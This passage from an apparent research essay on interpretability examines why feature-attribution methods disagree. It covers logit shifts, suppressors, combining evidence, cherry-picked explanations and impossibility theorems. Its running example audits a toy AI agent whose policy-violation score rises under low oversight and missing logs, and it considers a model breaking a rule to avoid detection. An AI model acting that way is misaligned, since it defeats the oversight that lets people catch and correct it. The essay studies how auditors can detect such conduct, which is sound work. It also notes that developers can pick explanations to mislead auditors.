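The simulations also showed errors that the choice of baseline does not explain. LRP-αβ, a variant of LRP that weights positive and negative relevance differently, gave scores close to guesswork for non-linear effects. When it keeps only positive relevance, it gives zero to features that lower the output. Gradient times input also did markedly worse on non-linear effects. Plain gradients were a poor measure of each feature's contribution throughout, but when 10 of 20 features had no effect, they separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly, at least for linear effects and categories.

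### Identical predictions with different gradients

Two auditors can also get different results because they explain different outputs of the same model. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out how serious this can be for logits. Add the same function g(x) to every logit fᵢ(x). The softmax then gives

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

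because exp(g) cancels from the top and bottom. Every probability stays the same on every input, but the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be anything.

Suppose the toy agent has two options, "violates the policy" with logit f and "complies" with logit 0, so the probability of a violation is 0.79. Adding g = x₁ − 0.3·x₃ to both logits leaves that probability unchanged, but the gradient of the "violates" logit changes from (0, 0, 0.3) to (1, 0, 0). The only feature with any credit is now low oversight instead of urgency. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values for this logit also change, from (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) to (1.5, 0.5, 0).

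*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the trick on an image classifier. Altering the network badly distorted heat maps based on logits but did not change those based on probabilities. A developer could use this to mislead an auditor, and tests of the model's predictions would not detect it. It is less clear how much the problem affects honest developers. Srinivas and Fleuret note that logit gradients in ordinary networks contain a lot of meaningful structure, and their experiments link this structure to how well the logits capture the distribution of the training data.

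An auditor can avoid the problem by explaining probabilities or the difference between two logits, since g cancels from both. Choosing between these outputs also changes the question being asked. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the sign of a feature's attribution, and even which feature ranks first, can depend on whether the analyst explains a model's probability, log-odds or final yes-or-no decision.

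The problem with gradients extends beyond logits. Srinivas observes in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. He recommends training models to be smooth, which makes their gradients less arbitrary. Developers can follow this advice, but an auditor usually has to take the model as it is.

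### Features that carry no information about the target

A model can make better predictions by using a feature that is uninformative about the target on its own. For example, suppose one microphone picks up a signal z mixed with machine noise η, and a second picks up only the noise. The inputs are x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η. x₂ alone doesn't help predict z, but the model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor. If z is 1 and η is 3, gradient times input assigns 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂.

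*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a version of this problem and shows that gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both kinds of Shapley value all give credit to the suppressor. The suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature, so looking only at the top features doesn't exclude it. A few methods that use the statistics of the data give it zero, including one that scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats credit for suppressors as a general defect of current methods.

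Whether crediting x₂ is a defect depends on the claim being made. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, so by their definition the credit is a mistake. But f = x₁ − x₂ relies on x₂, since any change in x₂ changes the output. An auditor would therefore be right to report that the output depended on x₂, but wrong to say that the model uses x₂ as a sign of whatever it predicts. If nationality had a high score in a screening model, for example, the model might be using it to correct a bias in another feature.

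Some attributions are harder to defend. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. In the first set, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it worked as a shortcut. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third there was no watermark. The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut, and their accuracy dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

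Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups of networks. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much attribution that area received, while whether it had been a shortcut in training explained at most 3%. Some of the attribution may be correct, because networks that had never seen a watermark also became less accurate on marked images. But an auditor who took a highlighted watermark as proof of a learned shortcut would have been wrong about two of the three groups. Comparing the methods would not have revealed the error, because all five agreed.

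### A test for real conflict

If methods measure different things, a finding has to name its method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compares an unspecified claim that explanations are stable to a claim of statistical significance that leaves out the test. Before treating two attributions as contradictory, an auditor should check that they have four things in common:

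1. **The output score.** Both explain the same logit, probability or difference between logits.
2. **The feature units.** Both score words, or both score pixels, and both report either rates of change or contributions.
3. **The reference.** Both compare the input with the same baseline or the same set of examples.
4. **The perturbations.** Both make the same changes to the input with the same weights, follow the same path where there is one, and mean the same thing by an absent feature.

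Sarpong and Commey propose a similar procedure and add that the auditor should measure each method's approximation error. They also hold that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share specifications. The toy model is a counterexample. Occlusion and Shapley values fail the fourth check because they remove different sets of features, but their scores of 0 and 0.5 together show that low oversight has an effect in some combinations but not in the present one. This is a sign of overlap that neither score would give alone.

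When two attributions pass all four checks, exact calculations should give the same answer. Any remaining conflict points to estimation error or a defective method. Estimation error is common with Shapley values because analysts sample the orders of arrival. With only 10 random orders in the toy model, there is an 11% chance that low oversight or missing logs will score below urgency. The standard error is 0.5/√m for m orders, so it falls from 0.16 with 10 orders to 0.016 with 1,000. Analysts can check Integrated Gradients for estimation error because its scores must add up to the change in output. If an analyst evaluates the gradient only at one third, two thirds and the end of the line, the scores are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.3. They add up to 0.97 instead of 1.3, so the analyst needs more points.

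If the disagreement persists as the number of samples or steps grows, the auditor should suspect the method or the software. For example, a version of LRP that discards negative relevance will still give zero to a feature that lowers the output, no matter how much computation the auditor uses.

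## The argument that disagreement destroys evidential value

An auditor who knows how often attribution methods conflict might decide to ignore them all. The reasoning would run as follows:

1. Attribution methods conflict about the same output.
2. Conflicting attributions cannot all be right.
3. The auditor cannot tell which of them is right.
4. Therefore, no attribution supports a reliance claim.

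*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) defends a similar conclusion for disputes such as an appeal against a refused loan.

### Do the methods conflict?

They often do, and the rate of conflict sets a minimum on their errors even when nobody knows the right answers. If a yes-or-no question has one right answer and two methods answer it differently, one of them is wrong. Therefore

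error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ rate of conflict

In DistilBERT, two methods rank about 45% of word pairs in opposite orders. If each pair has one correct order, the two methods must get at least 22.5% of pairs wrong on average.

However, an audit rarely depends on the order of every pair of features. Two methods can rank ten features differently and still both put a sentence about weak oversight at the top. Some pairs of methods also agree closely, as LIME and KernelSHAP did on photographs. The conclusion covers every attribution, including those no other method contradicts, so the argument must also assume that frequent conflict makes the methods untrustworthy even where they agree. The inequality gives this assumption some support, but a test that is wrong 22.5% of the time can still be useful.

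### Can conflicting attributions all be right?

Audit reports use ordinary language, in which many of these conflicts look like contradictions because only one feature can have mattered most. One data scientist, given two explanations that disagreed about a bankruptcy, told Krishna and colleagues that the prediction was trustworthy under one explanation but not the other. They also suggest that different methods are more likely to produce "differently false explanations" of more complex models.

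However, this premise does not hold in general, because methods that measure different things can conflict and both be correct, as occlusion and Shapley values do in the toy model. Neely and colleagues similarly argue that a ranking of the input words may capture only a small part of what a model does, so many different rankings could be equally faithful to it.

A defender of the argument could limit it to attributions that use the same output score, feature units, reference and perturbations. But any remaining conflict would then come from estimation error or a faulty method, and an auditor can check for both.

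The premise is more plausible when an auditor uses two methods to test the same claim. For example, the claim might be that an agent's score for violating a policy would have been lower under normal oversight, with everything else unchanged. Occlusion measures this directly. Integrated Gradients measures something else, but an auditor might still take a high attribution score as a sign that the claim is true. Both methods' scores can be calculated correctly, but if the auditor concludes from one that the claim is true and from the other that it is false, one of those conclusions is wrong.

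*Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga 2009) distinguishes inconsistent evidence from incongruous evidence. Evidence is inconsistent when one source supports a hypothesis and another supports its negation. It is incongruous when sources produce results in different "languages", which scientists can compare only by making further assumptions. Reading an Integrated Gradients score of 0.5 as a yes requires such an assumption, which is false in the toy model because restoring oversight alone changes nothing.

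### Can the auditor tell which is right?

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision, so researchers have nothing to check an explanation against. Researchers can rule out unreasonable methods, such as those whose scores do not depend on the model. But they cannot show that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another, just as they cannot for two ways of clustering the same data.

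This is a strong defence of the third premise, but it undermines the second. If no fact determines which explanation is right, differing explanations do not contradict each other. The argument works only if there is a right answer and the auditor cannot find it.

When attribution methods disagree, whether an auditor can find evidence favoring one of them is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the claim being checked. An auditor who can run the model can delete a sentence from the prompt and see whether the score falls. No equally simple test exists for the claim that the sentence mattered most. Researchers can also build models whose correct attributions they know and count how often each method is wrong. When they don't know the correct attribution, they can use faithfulness scores, although these can conflict too.

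### Does conflict leave no evidence?

When an auditor cannot tell which of two methods is right about a particular output, the results can still be evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. A method "flags" a feature if it ranks the feature among its top few.

| | Flags if the model relies on the feature | Flags if it does not | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of no flag |
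|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 | 0.29 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

Each likelihood ratio measures the strength of a result as evidence, such as 0.8/0.3 for a flag from A. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, explain when these ratios can be multiplied together. The two results have to be independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. In other words, for someone who already knew whether the model relied on the feature, A's result would carry no information about B's. In that case

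new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of A's result × likelihood ratio of B's result

A prior probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If A flags the feature and B does not, the new odds are 0.25 × 2.67 × 0.67 = 0.44, which is a probability of about 31%.

| Result | Probability that the model relies on the feature |
|---|---|
| Neither method run | 20% |
| A flags, B not run | 40% |
| Both flag | 50% |
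| A flags, B does not | 31% |
| B flags, A does not | 10% |
| Neither flags | 5% |

The conflict reduces the probability from 40% to 31%, which is still well above the auditor's initial 20%. With these numbers, the two methods would conflict on about 46% of claims, almost exactly as often as real methods did over word pairs in DistilBERT. Even methods that conflict this often can therefore provide evidence.

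The argument is much stronger if the auditor does not know which method is more accurate. The auditor then knows only that one method flagged the feature and the other did not. This outcome has a probability of 0.44 if the model relies on the feature and 0.46 if it does not, so the conflict is almost worthless as evidence. It lowers the probability that the model relies on the feature only from 20% to 19%. Two flags would still raise that probability to 50%, because when both methods flag the feature, it does not matter which is more accurate.

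Auditors seldom know error rates this exactly. Suppose that method A flags 80% of the features that a model relies on, but that its false-flag rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. A flag from A alone could then raise the probability from 20% to as much as 67%, or leave it at 20%. If the auditor considers false-flag rates of 30% and 80% equally likely, averaging over them gives a probability of 27%. But this result depends on how likely the auditor thinks each rate is, which may be a guess. The auditor could then honestly report that the flag's weight is unknown, but not that it is zero.

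### When agreement misleads

The 50% for two flags also assumes that A and B are independent. If B always gives the same result as A, its flag adds no evidence and the probability stays at 40%. An auditor can pair such methods by accident. In some networks, LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input, so an auditor who cites both is counting one result twice.

Philosophers of science call a result robust when several independent methods support it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes how scientists use different methods to "triangulate" on a phenomenon and tell real things from artifacts. He warns that the methods must be at least partly independent, and that scientists who wrongly assume independence will see robustness where there is none.

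Stegenga and Menon give the example of the mesosome, a structure that biologists thought they had discovered inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. They saw it with both light and electron microscopes, and after preserving the bacteria in several ways. Most biologists now think it was an artifact of sample preparation. But a conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it shares a weakness. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA can pass hereditary traits from one type of bacteria to another. Critics reasonably objected that all six used the same purification method, which might have left some protein in the sample, but the conclusion was right.

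Attribution methods can share weaknesses, such as an unsuitable baseline. All five methods that Clark and colleagues tested highlighted a watermark even in networks that had never learned it as a shortcut.

Using methods that work in very different ways does not guarantee independence either. In another of Stegenga and Menon's examples, a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, while 40% of the others have each. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so together the clues lower the probability to 33%.

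Something similar can happen with methods A and B. If their flag rates stay the same but their flags coincide as often as those rates allow, both methods flag the feature with probability 0.6 when the model relies on it and 0.3 when it does not. Two flags then give a 33% probability that the model relies on the feature, less than the 40% given by a flag from A when B's result is unknown. A flag from A without one from B occurs only when the model relies on the feature, so this conflict would prove that it does. The case is extreme, but it shows that auditors need to know how often methods make the same mistakes as well as how often each is wrong. Stegenga and Menon admit that their examples are contrived, and add that scientists usually find it hard to verify independence.

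The philosopher Schupbach raises another difficulty, which Stegenga and Menon discuss. Even if a claim is false, something else may explain the first result and make the second more likely. For instance, a model might react strangely to a blank baseline, which would produce false flags in every method that uses one. Schupbach therefore bases his account of diverse evidence on explanation instead of probabilistic independence. An auditor could apply this by choosing a second method that would rule out a specific alternative explanation of the first result, such as one with a different baseline in this example.

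### Agreement as a test of quality

Some researchers have used agreement between attribution methods to judge the methods. Neely and colleagues trace this practice to a 2019 paper in which Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's output, partly because the weights correlated weakly with other attributions. Later researchers presented higher correlations as a sign that they had made attention more faithful.

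Neely and colleagues object that this assumes there is an ideal ranking and that better methods correlate more strongly with it. The methods they tested mostly disagreed, so if the assumption were right, at most one of them would be close to the ideal. They think it more likely that the assumption is wrong. If several rankings are equally faithful, good methods can correlate weakly with each other and look worse than they are. They make an exception for cases where researchers know the correct ranking and can compare a method with that instead of with another method.

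Developers can also increase agreement without improving any method. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks both to predict accurately and to make two attribution methods agree. Agreement also rose between other methods. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that SmoothGrad and LIME put in the same order rose from 56% to 79%, with a small loss of accuracy. The researchers expected the training to make the networks more like linear models, in which case the extra agreement would reflect a real change in the networks. But they also point out that agreement alone does not make a model more interpretable. An auditor who used agreement as a measure of trustworthiness would rate these networks higher simply because their developers had trained for agreement.

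### What to do with conflicting evidence

Stegenga thinks that robustness is least helpful when scientists most need guidance. If independent methods conflict, he writes, robustness is "worse than useless", because using several methods caused the problem. In his example, clinical experience suggested that influenza spreads by close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments suggested that it can also travel through the air. Health authorities had to decide whether hospital staff needed cheap surgical masks or expensive fitted ones. British guidelines appealed to the "balance of evidence", but Stegenga argues that nobody had a principled way to work out that balance.

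*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022), a reply to Stegenga that draws on clinical research, defends robustness as an aim of scientific inquiry. It fits well with Wimsatt's account, in which explaining why methods disagree is part of the work. In the toy model, an auditor who worked out why occlusion and Shapley values conflict would know to remove low oversight and missing logs together, which lowers the score from 1.3 to 0.3.

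Stegenga's complaint about combining evidence is harder to answer. The likelihood calculation is a principled method, and Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* develops further rules for how experimenters should update on new results. But the calculation needs error rates and some knowledge of how the errors overlap. Without them, an auditor who writes that most attributions point to weak oversight has the same problem as the mask guidelines.

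### Choosing the convenient attribution

All these calculations assume that the auditor sees every result, but a developer may show only some of them. Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative settings, where everyone has the same goal, and adversarial ones, where the explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests. Engineers debugging their own model can benefit from several conflicting explanations, because each may suggest a different fault, but a bank that has refused someone a loan has a reason to pick the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

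Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways a provider can choose an explanation that suits it without changing the model or the data. The provider can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a random method until it gives a suitable result. The chosen explanation is still technically correct.

Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with an applicant who was refused credit. Several algorithms looked for changes to the application that would have reversed the decision. One changed only the applicant's other investments, another changed only the bank account, and a third changed all 14 features. By choosing among the algorithms, a lender could include any feature in its explanation. These are counterfactual explanations, not attributions, but Goethals and colleagues argue that the same problem affects both.

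The invented error rates of method A show how much selection can matter. A developer says that its screening model does not use nationality, and a single run of method A does not flag nationality. The probability of that result is 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the result supports the claim by a factor of 3.5. Suppose instead that the developer tries ten variants of the method, each with the same error rates and independent errors, and reports one that did not flag nationality. The developer is almost certain to find such a variant if the claim is true, and has an 89% chance of finding one if it is false. The factor drops to about 1.1, although the published result looks the same.

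Selection can also produce false alarms. An investigator who suspects that a model relied on some feature and tries up to ten variants until one flags it will succeed 97% of the time even if the model did not rely on it. The investigator need not be acting in bad faith, since practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study often preferred the attribution that matched their intuition. A company can also be in both of Bordt and colleagues' settings, wanting accurate explanations while it debugs a model and reassuring ones when it seeks approval to release it.

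### Fixing the method in advance

One remedy is for the auditor to choose the method before anyone sees a result. In the nationality example, this would restore the factor of 3.5. The auditor would also have to fix in advance the rule for what counts as a flag and every setting that affects the scores, including the number of samples and the random seed. The auditor could choose several methods, provided they report them all.

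Disclosing the method afterwards is a weaker safeguard. A developer could truthfully disclose the settings of the run it published without mentioning the other nine. Goethals and colleagues want regulators to require disclosure as a short-term measure, but accept that it would remove only some of the provider's freedom. In the longer term, they want governments to agree on which methods to use in which situations, give the people affected a say, and require independent external audits.

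Bordt and colleagues doubt that prescribing an explanation method is enough, because the developer still chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. The two models may really depend on different features, so this is less of a problem for an auditor assessing one particular model.

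More worryingly, they also found that the SHAP explanations of two classifiers were hard to tell apart, even though one detected breast cancer with 96% accuracy and the other, of the same kind, had been trained on random labels. The scores may have been accurate in both cases, because a model trained on random labels still depends on its inputs. But a reader could not have used them to tell which model was any good at detecting cancer.

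The developer can also influence attributions by choosing the reference data. In a small example with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues explained the same prediction twice, comparing it first with one group and then with the whole population. The change moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. The auditor should therefore choose the reference data, and should preferably announce the full audit plan only after the developer has handed over the final model. Even then, developers can deliberately build models that produce misleading attributions.

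Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the developer's explanations and test the model directly. They accept that some of these tests might resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. Their case is therefore strongest against attributions that a developer supplies in its own defence, and much weaker against those that an auditor plans, computes and reports in full.

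## What an attribution can prove about model behaviour

An auditor may still not know what a small change to the prompt would do, even after choosing one attribution method in advance, computing it exactly and reporting every score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this for a large group of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their objection applies even to a single method, or to several methods that agree.

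### Two models with the same score

Suppose that x measures how urgently a prompt is worded, and that the output is a model's score for violating a policy. The baseline is x = 0 and the actual prompt has x = 1. The model could be either of these:

steady: f(x) = x

peaked: f(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x from there on

| Urgency x | Steady model | Peaked model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
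| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 (actual prompt) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Urgency is the only feature, so any method that satisfies completeness must give it a score of 1 in both models. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the peaked model's slope, which is 3 over the first half of the line and −1 over the second, to get 1. But a slightly more urgent prompt would raise the steady model's output and lower the peaked model's. The auditor can't tell from the score whether the output will rise or fall, though they could find out by running the model once at x = 1.1.

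### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output if the method uses many baseline inputs. Linearity means that attributions add when models do. If a model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone:

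score of feature i = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

Integrated Gradients and the usual interventional version of SHAP both behave this way.

The model class, meaning all the models that the auditor has not ruled out, must also be rich enough to contain models that behave one way near the input and take quite different values further away. Linear models are not rich enough, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere and the auditor can recover that slope from a complete score. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are enough, and small neural networks can produce them. The peaked model, 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), needs only two ReLU units.

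Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the auditor's question as a hypothesis test. In the urgency example, the auditor looks at the scores and answers either "more urgency would lower the output" or "more urgency would raise it", perhaps with the help of a coin. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "lower" when that is true, and specificity is the probability of answering "raise" when that is true. Both are worst cases, taken over every model in the class for which the answer is correct. The theorem is

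specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "lower" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. No test that uses only the scores can do better than guessing this way.

The proof generalises the urgency example. It starts with two functions, one rising and one falling near the input, and extends each to the baseline so that the output changes by the same amount s. Richness guarantees that the class contains both functions, and completeness gives both a score of s. Any test therefore returns "lower" with the same probability t for both. Its sensitivity is at most t because of the falling function, and its specificity is at most 1 − t because of the rising one, so they sum to at most 1. If the model has other features, linearity keeps their functions from changing this feature's score.

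The paper's appendix extends the result to several features at once, which matters for rankings. For example, with an input of (1,1) and a baseline of (0,0), x₁ scores 2 and x₂ scores 1 in both 2x₁ + x₂ and 2·min(1, 2x₁) + x₂. But a small change to x₁ has twice the effect of the same change to x₂ in the first model, and no effect in the second.

### Three tasks, and trained networks

The paper applies the theorem to three uses of attributions. The most general is to describe how a model behaves near an input, as in the urgency example. Another is algorithmic recourse, where someone refused a loan wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. If savings behaved like urgency in the peaked model, an applicant who read the positive score as advice to save more would lower their chances.

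The remaining task is to find out whether a model depends on a spurious feature such as a watermark. Let x be the strength of the watermark, with 0 as the baseline and 1 as the input. The models f(x) = 1 and f(x) = |1 − 2x| both output 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, so the watermark scores 0 in each. The first model ignores the watermark, but fading it from 1 to 0.9 lowers the second model's output from 1 to 0.8.

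Bilodeau and colleagues also found this failure in trained networks, not only in functions designed to cause it. They compared the sensitivity and specificity of rules that turn an attribution score into a yes or a no with those of guessing. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem describes the worst case over the model class, so an attribution can still be useful evidence. Suppose that a score above 0.5 occurs in 80% of trained networks whose output rises at the input, and in 20% of those whose output falls. Such a score then favours "rises" by a factor of 4, even though the class still contains the peaked model. However, the auditor has to estimate that factor from experiments on models like the one under audit, because it can't be derived from the axioms that a method satisfies.

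The impossibility result also doesn't apply to gradients, because they are not complete. The gradient at x = 1 is 1 for the steady model and −1 for the peaked one, so its sign correctly shows whether a very small increase in x raises or lowers each model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can answer questions about small enough changes, while complete and linear methods can't. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the function bends.

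The paper's theorem does not cover the conditional version of SHAP. That version can credit a feature that the model ignores, as Janzing and his co-authors showed with an example of two identical features, so the formula for a sum of separate functions does not hold for it. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make conditional SHAP a better guide to what the model would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that auditors define the task concretely and then run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Repeated runs take little time and compute for a credit model but far more for an AI agent that works for hours on each task. Rare triggers are also hard to find this way. If a fraction p of the possible changes would alter the output, m random queries miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. This probability is 5% for 300 queries when p is 1%, but 98% even for 20,000 queries when p is one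 in a million.

Later papers sometimes describe the result too broadly. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both properties. Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so disagreement is mathematically unavoidable, but the theorem doesn't concern disagreement. Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give urgency a score of 1 in both models, and all three fail to tell the models apart.

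*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a different theorem, about correlated features. If retraining produces equally good models that rank two features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to every model, stay the same across retraining and place one of the two features above the other. This limits claims about a training procedure, but an auditor of one finished model only needs a ranking that is faithful to that model.

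### When one explanation narrows down the model

Knowing more about the model shrinks the class, and the theorem may then no longer apply. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, work out how much an outsider has to know. They start with all the functions in a class that make the observed prediction, and keep those that would also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions F can fit random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1 at n random points:

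complexity of F = average over points and labels of [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its gradient, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11 depending on the exact point. SHAP draws on a much wider region than a gradient, but it is still uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for an input depend only on the function's overall average and its values at points that share at least one coordinate with the input. A deep enough tree can match that average and those values and still fit any labels elsewhere.

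Gradients become informative if their size and rate of change have known limits, and SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth, given enough points. For a function of one feature whose slope changes at a rate of at most β, the gradient correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls for any change in the feature smaller than 2|f′(x)|/β. With a slope of 1 and β = 10, that covers changes smaller than 0.2. Günther and colleagues also show that, when gradients are bounded in size, a gradient is informative if it comes with a guarantee that gradients vary slowly in a region around the input.

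They conclude that explanations are meaningless unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's local stability. This is too strong for an auditor with access to the model. Their definition measures what an explanation reveals about the function at random points, but an auditor may only want to know about one input, and a gradient gives the exact rate of change there. An auditor can also compute gradients at many nearby points, which often reveals instability, though it can't prove stability. But the definition is lenient in that it counts an explanation as informative if it reduces complexity at all.

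### Zero scores and learned attributions

Scores at many inputs can support conclusions that a score at one input cannot. But a feature is not necessarily irrelevant if its interventional SHAP value is zero for every input in the data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) give a counterexample in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Their data form a ring, and the output clearly varies with a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring.

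A smaller example shows how the scores can cancel. Take the two always-equal features from Janzing's example again, each 0 half the time and 1 half the time, but let the model be

f = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂

At (1,1), x₁ adds 0.5 if it arrives first and subtracts 0.5 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0. The same happens at (0,0). Yet at either point, changing x₁ alone changes the output by 1.

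The remedy is to compute SHAP values on every combination of the features' values, including combinations that never occur together. At (1,0) and (0,1), the SHAP value for x₁ is 0.5, which shows that the model depends on x₁. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature has no effect anywhere on this extended set if and only if its SHAP value is zero at every point in the set. In practice, an analyst shuffles each column of the data separately before running KernelSHAP, and a small average then justifies dropping the feature. A large average is harder to interpret, because the model may depend on the feature only for unrealistic inputs.

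Some researchers avoid the theorem by giving up its axioms. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rank a language model's internal components by learning which ones to leave intact so that a chosen loss stays low. They argue that the theorem does not apply, first because their method learns only an ordering, which stays the same if every score rises by a constant. That reason is weak on its own, because the theorem would still apply if someone kept only the ordering of SHAP scores. Any test that uses that ordering is also a test that uses the scores. Their second reason is better. The method directly optimises the task that the user specifies, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But the theorem doesn't apply to a random ordering either, so such a method still has to be judged by how well it does on the task.

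### Which audit claims the theorem reaches

A claim that the output depends on a feature compares the feature's actual value with an alternative, and what the theorem can prove depends on that alternative. In the urgency example, a score of 1 proves that both the steady and the peaked model would have had a lower output at the baseline, but it doesn't show what either would do with a slightly less urgent prompt. With several features, even the claim about the baseline can fail, because features can interact. In the toy model of the policy-violating agent, low oversight has a Shapley value of 0.5, although restoring oversight alone would not change the output.

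A zero attribution cannot prove that a model ignores a feature, as the watermark example shows. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three senses in which a model may not use a feature: the feature has no effect on any input, it has no effect in some region around this input, or it has a zero gradient at this input. Each sense implies the next, but not the reverse. A developer who says that a screening model ignores nationality means the first, and a zero attribution for one applicant doesn't establish it. A zero SHAP value doesn't establish even the third, since the watermark in |1 − 2x| has a SHAP value of 0 where the gradient is 2.

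Whether an attribution can prove a ranking claim depends on what "mattered more" means. If it means that the method assigns the feature a larger share of the change from the baseline, the scores settle the claim by definition. If it means that changing one feature would have had more effect than changing the other, the theorem applies, and the two models with scores of 2 and 1 are a counterexample.

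The theorem makes no assumptions about motives, but a claim that a model broke a rule to avoid detection implies that the model would behave differently if detection were more or less likely. A complete and linear attribution for a single output can't guarantee that this is true, so an investigator has to vary the chance of detection and observe what the model does.

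## Whether faithfulness scores can settle a disagreement

An auditor with two conflicting attributions can test both against the model by altering the input and recording how the output changes. A faithfulness score rates how well each attribution fits the result. The auditor could then trust the attribution with the better score, but there are many faithfulness scores, and they often rank the attributions differently.

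### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three well-known scores. Let s be the model's output, φ the list of attribution scores and R the set of features that the attribution ranks highest. Then

infidelity = average over changes I of ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

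sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Infidelity measures how far the fall in output predicted by the attribution is from the actual fall, so lower is better. I lists how much each feature changes, φ·I is the predicted fall, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Sufficiency is the output lost when only the top features remain, so lower is better despite the name. Comprehensiveness is the output lost when the top features are removed, so higher is better.

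In the toy model of the policy-violating agent, the gradient scores the three features 0, 0 and 0.3, while Integrated Gradients scores them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The gradient's top feature is urgency (x₃). Integrated Gradients ranks x₁ and x₂ equally, and this comparison uses x₁, low oversight. Removing urgency lowers the output by 0.3, while removing low oversight doesn't change it, so the gradient does better on comprehensiveness. But keeping only low oversight lowers the output by 0.3, while keeping only urgency lowers it by 1.0, so Integrated Gradients does better on sufficiency.

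| Faithfulness score | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | 0.3 | 0 | Gradient |
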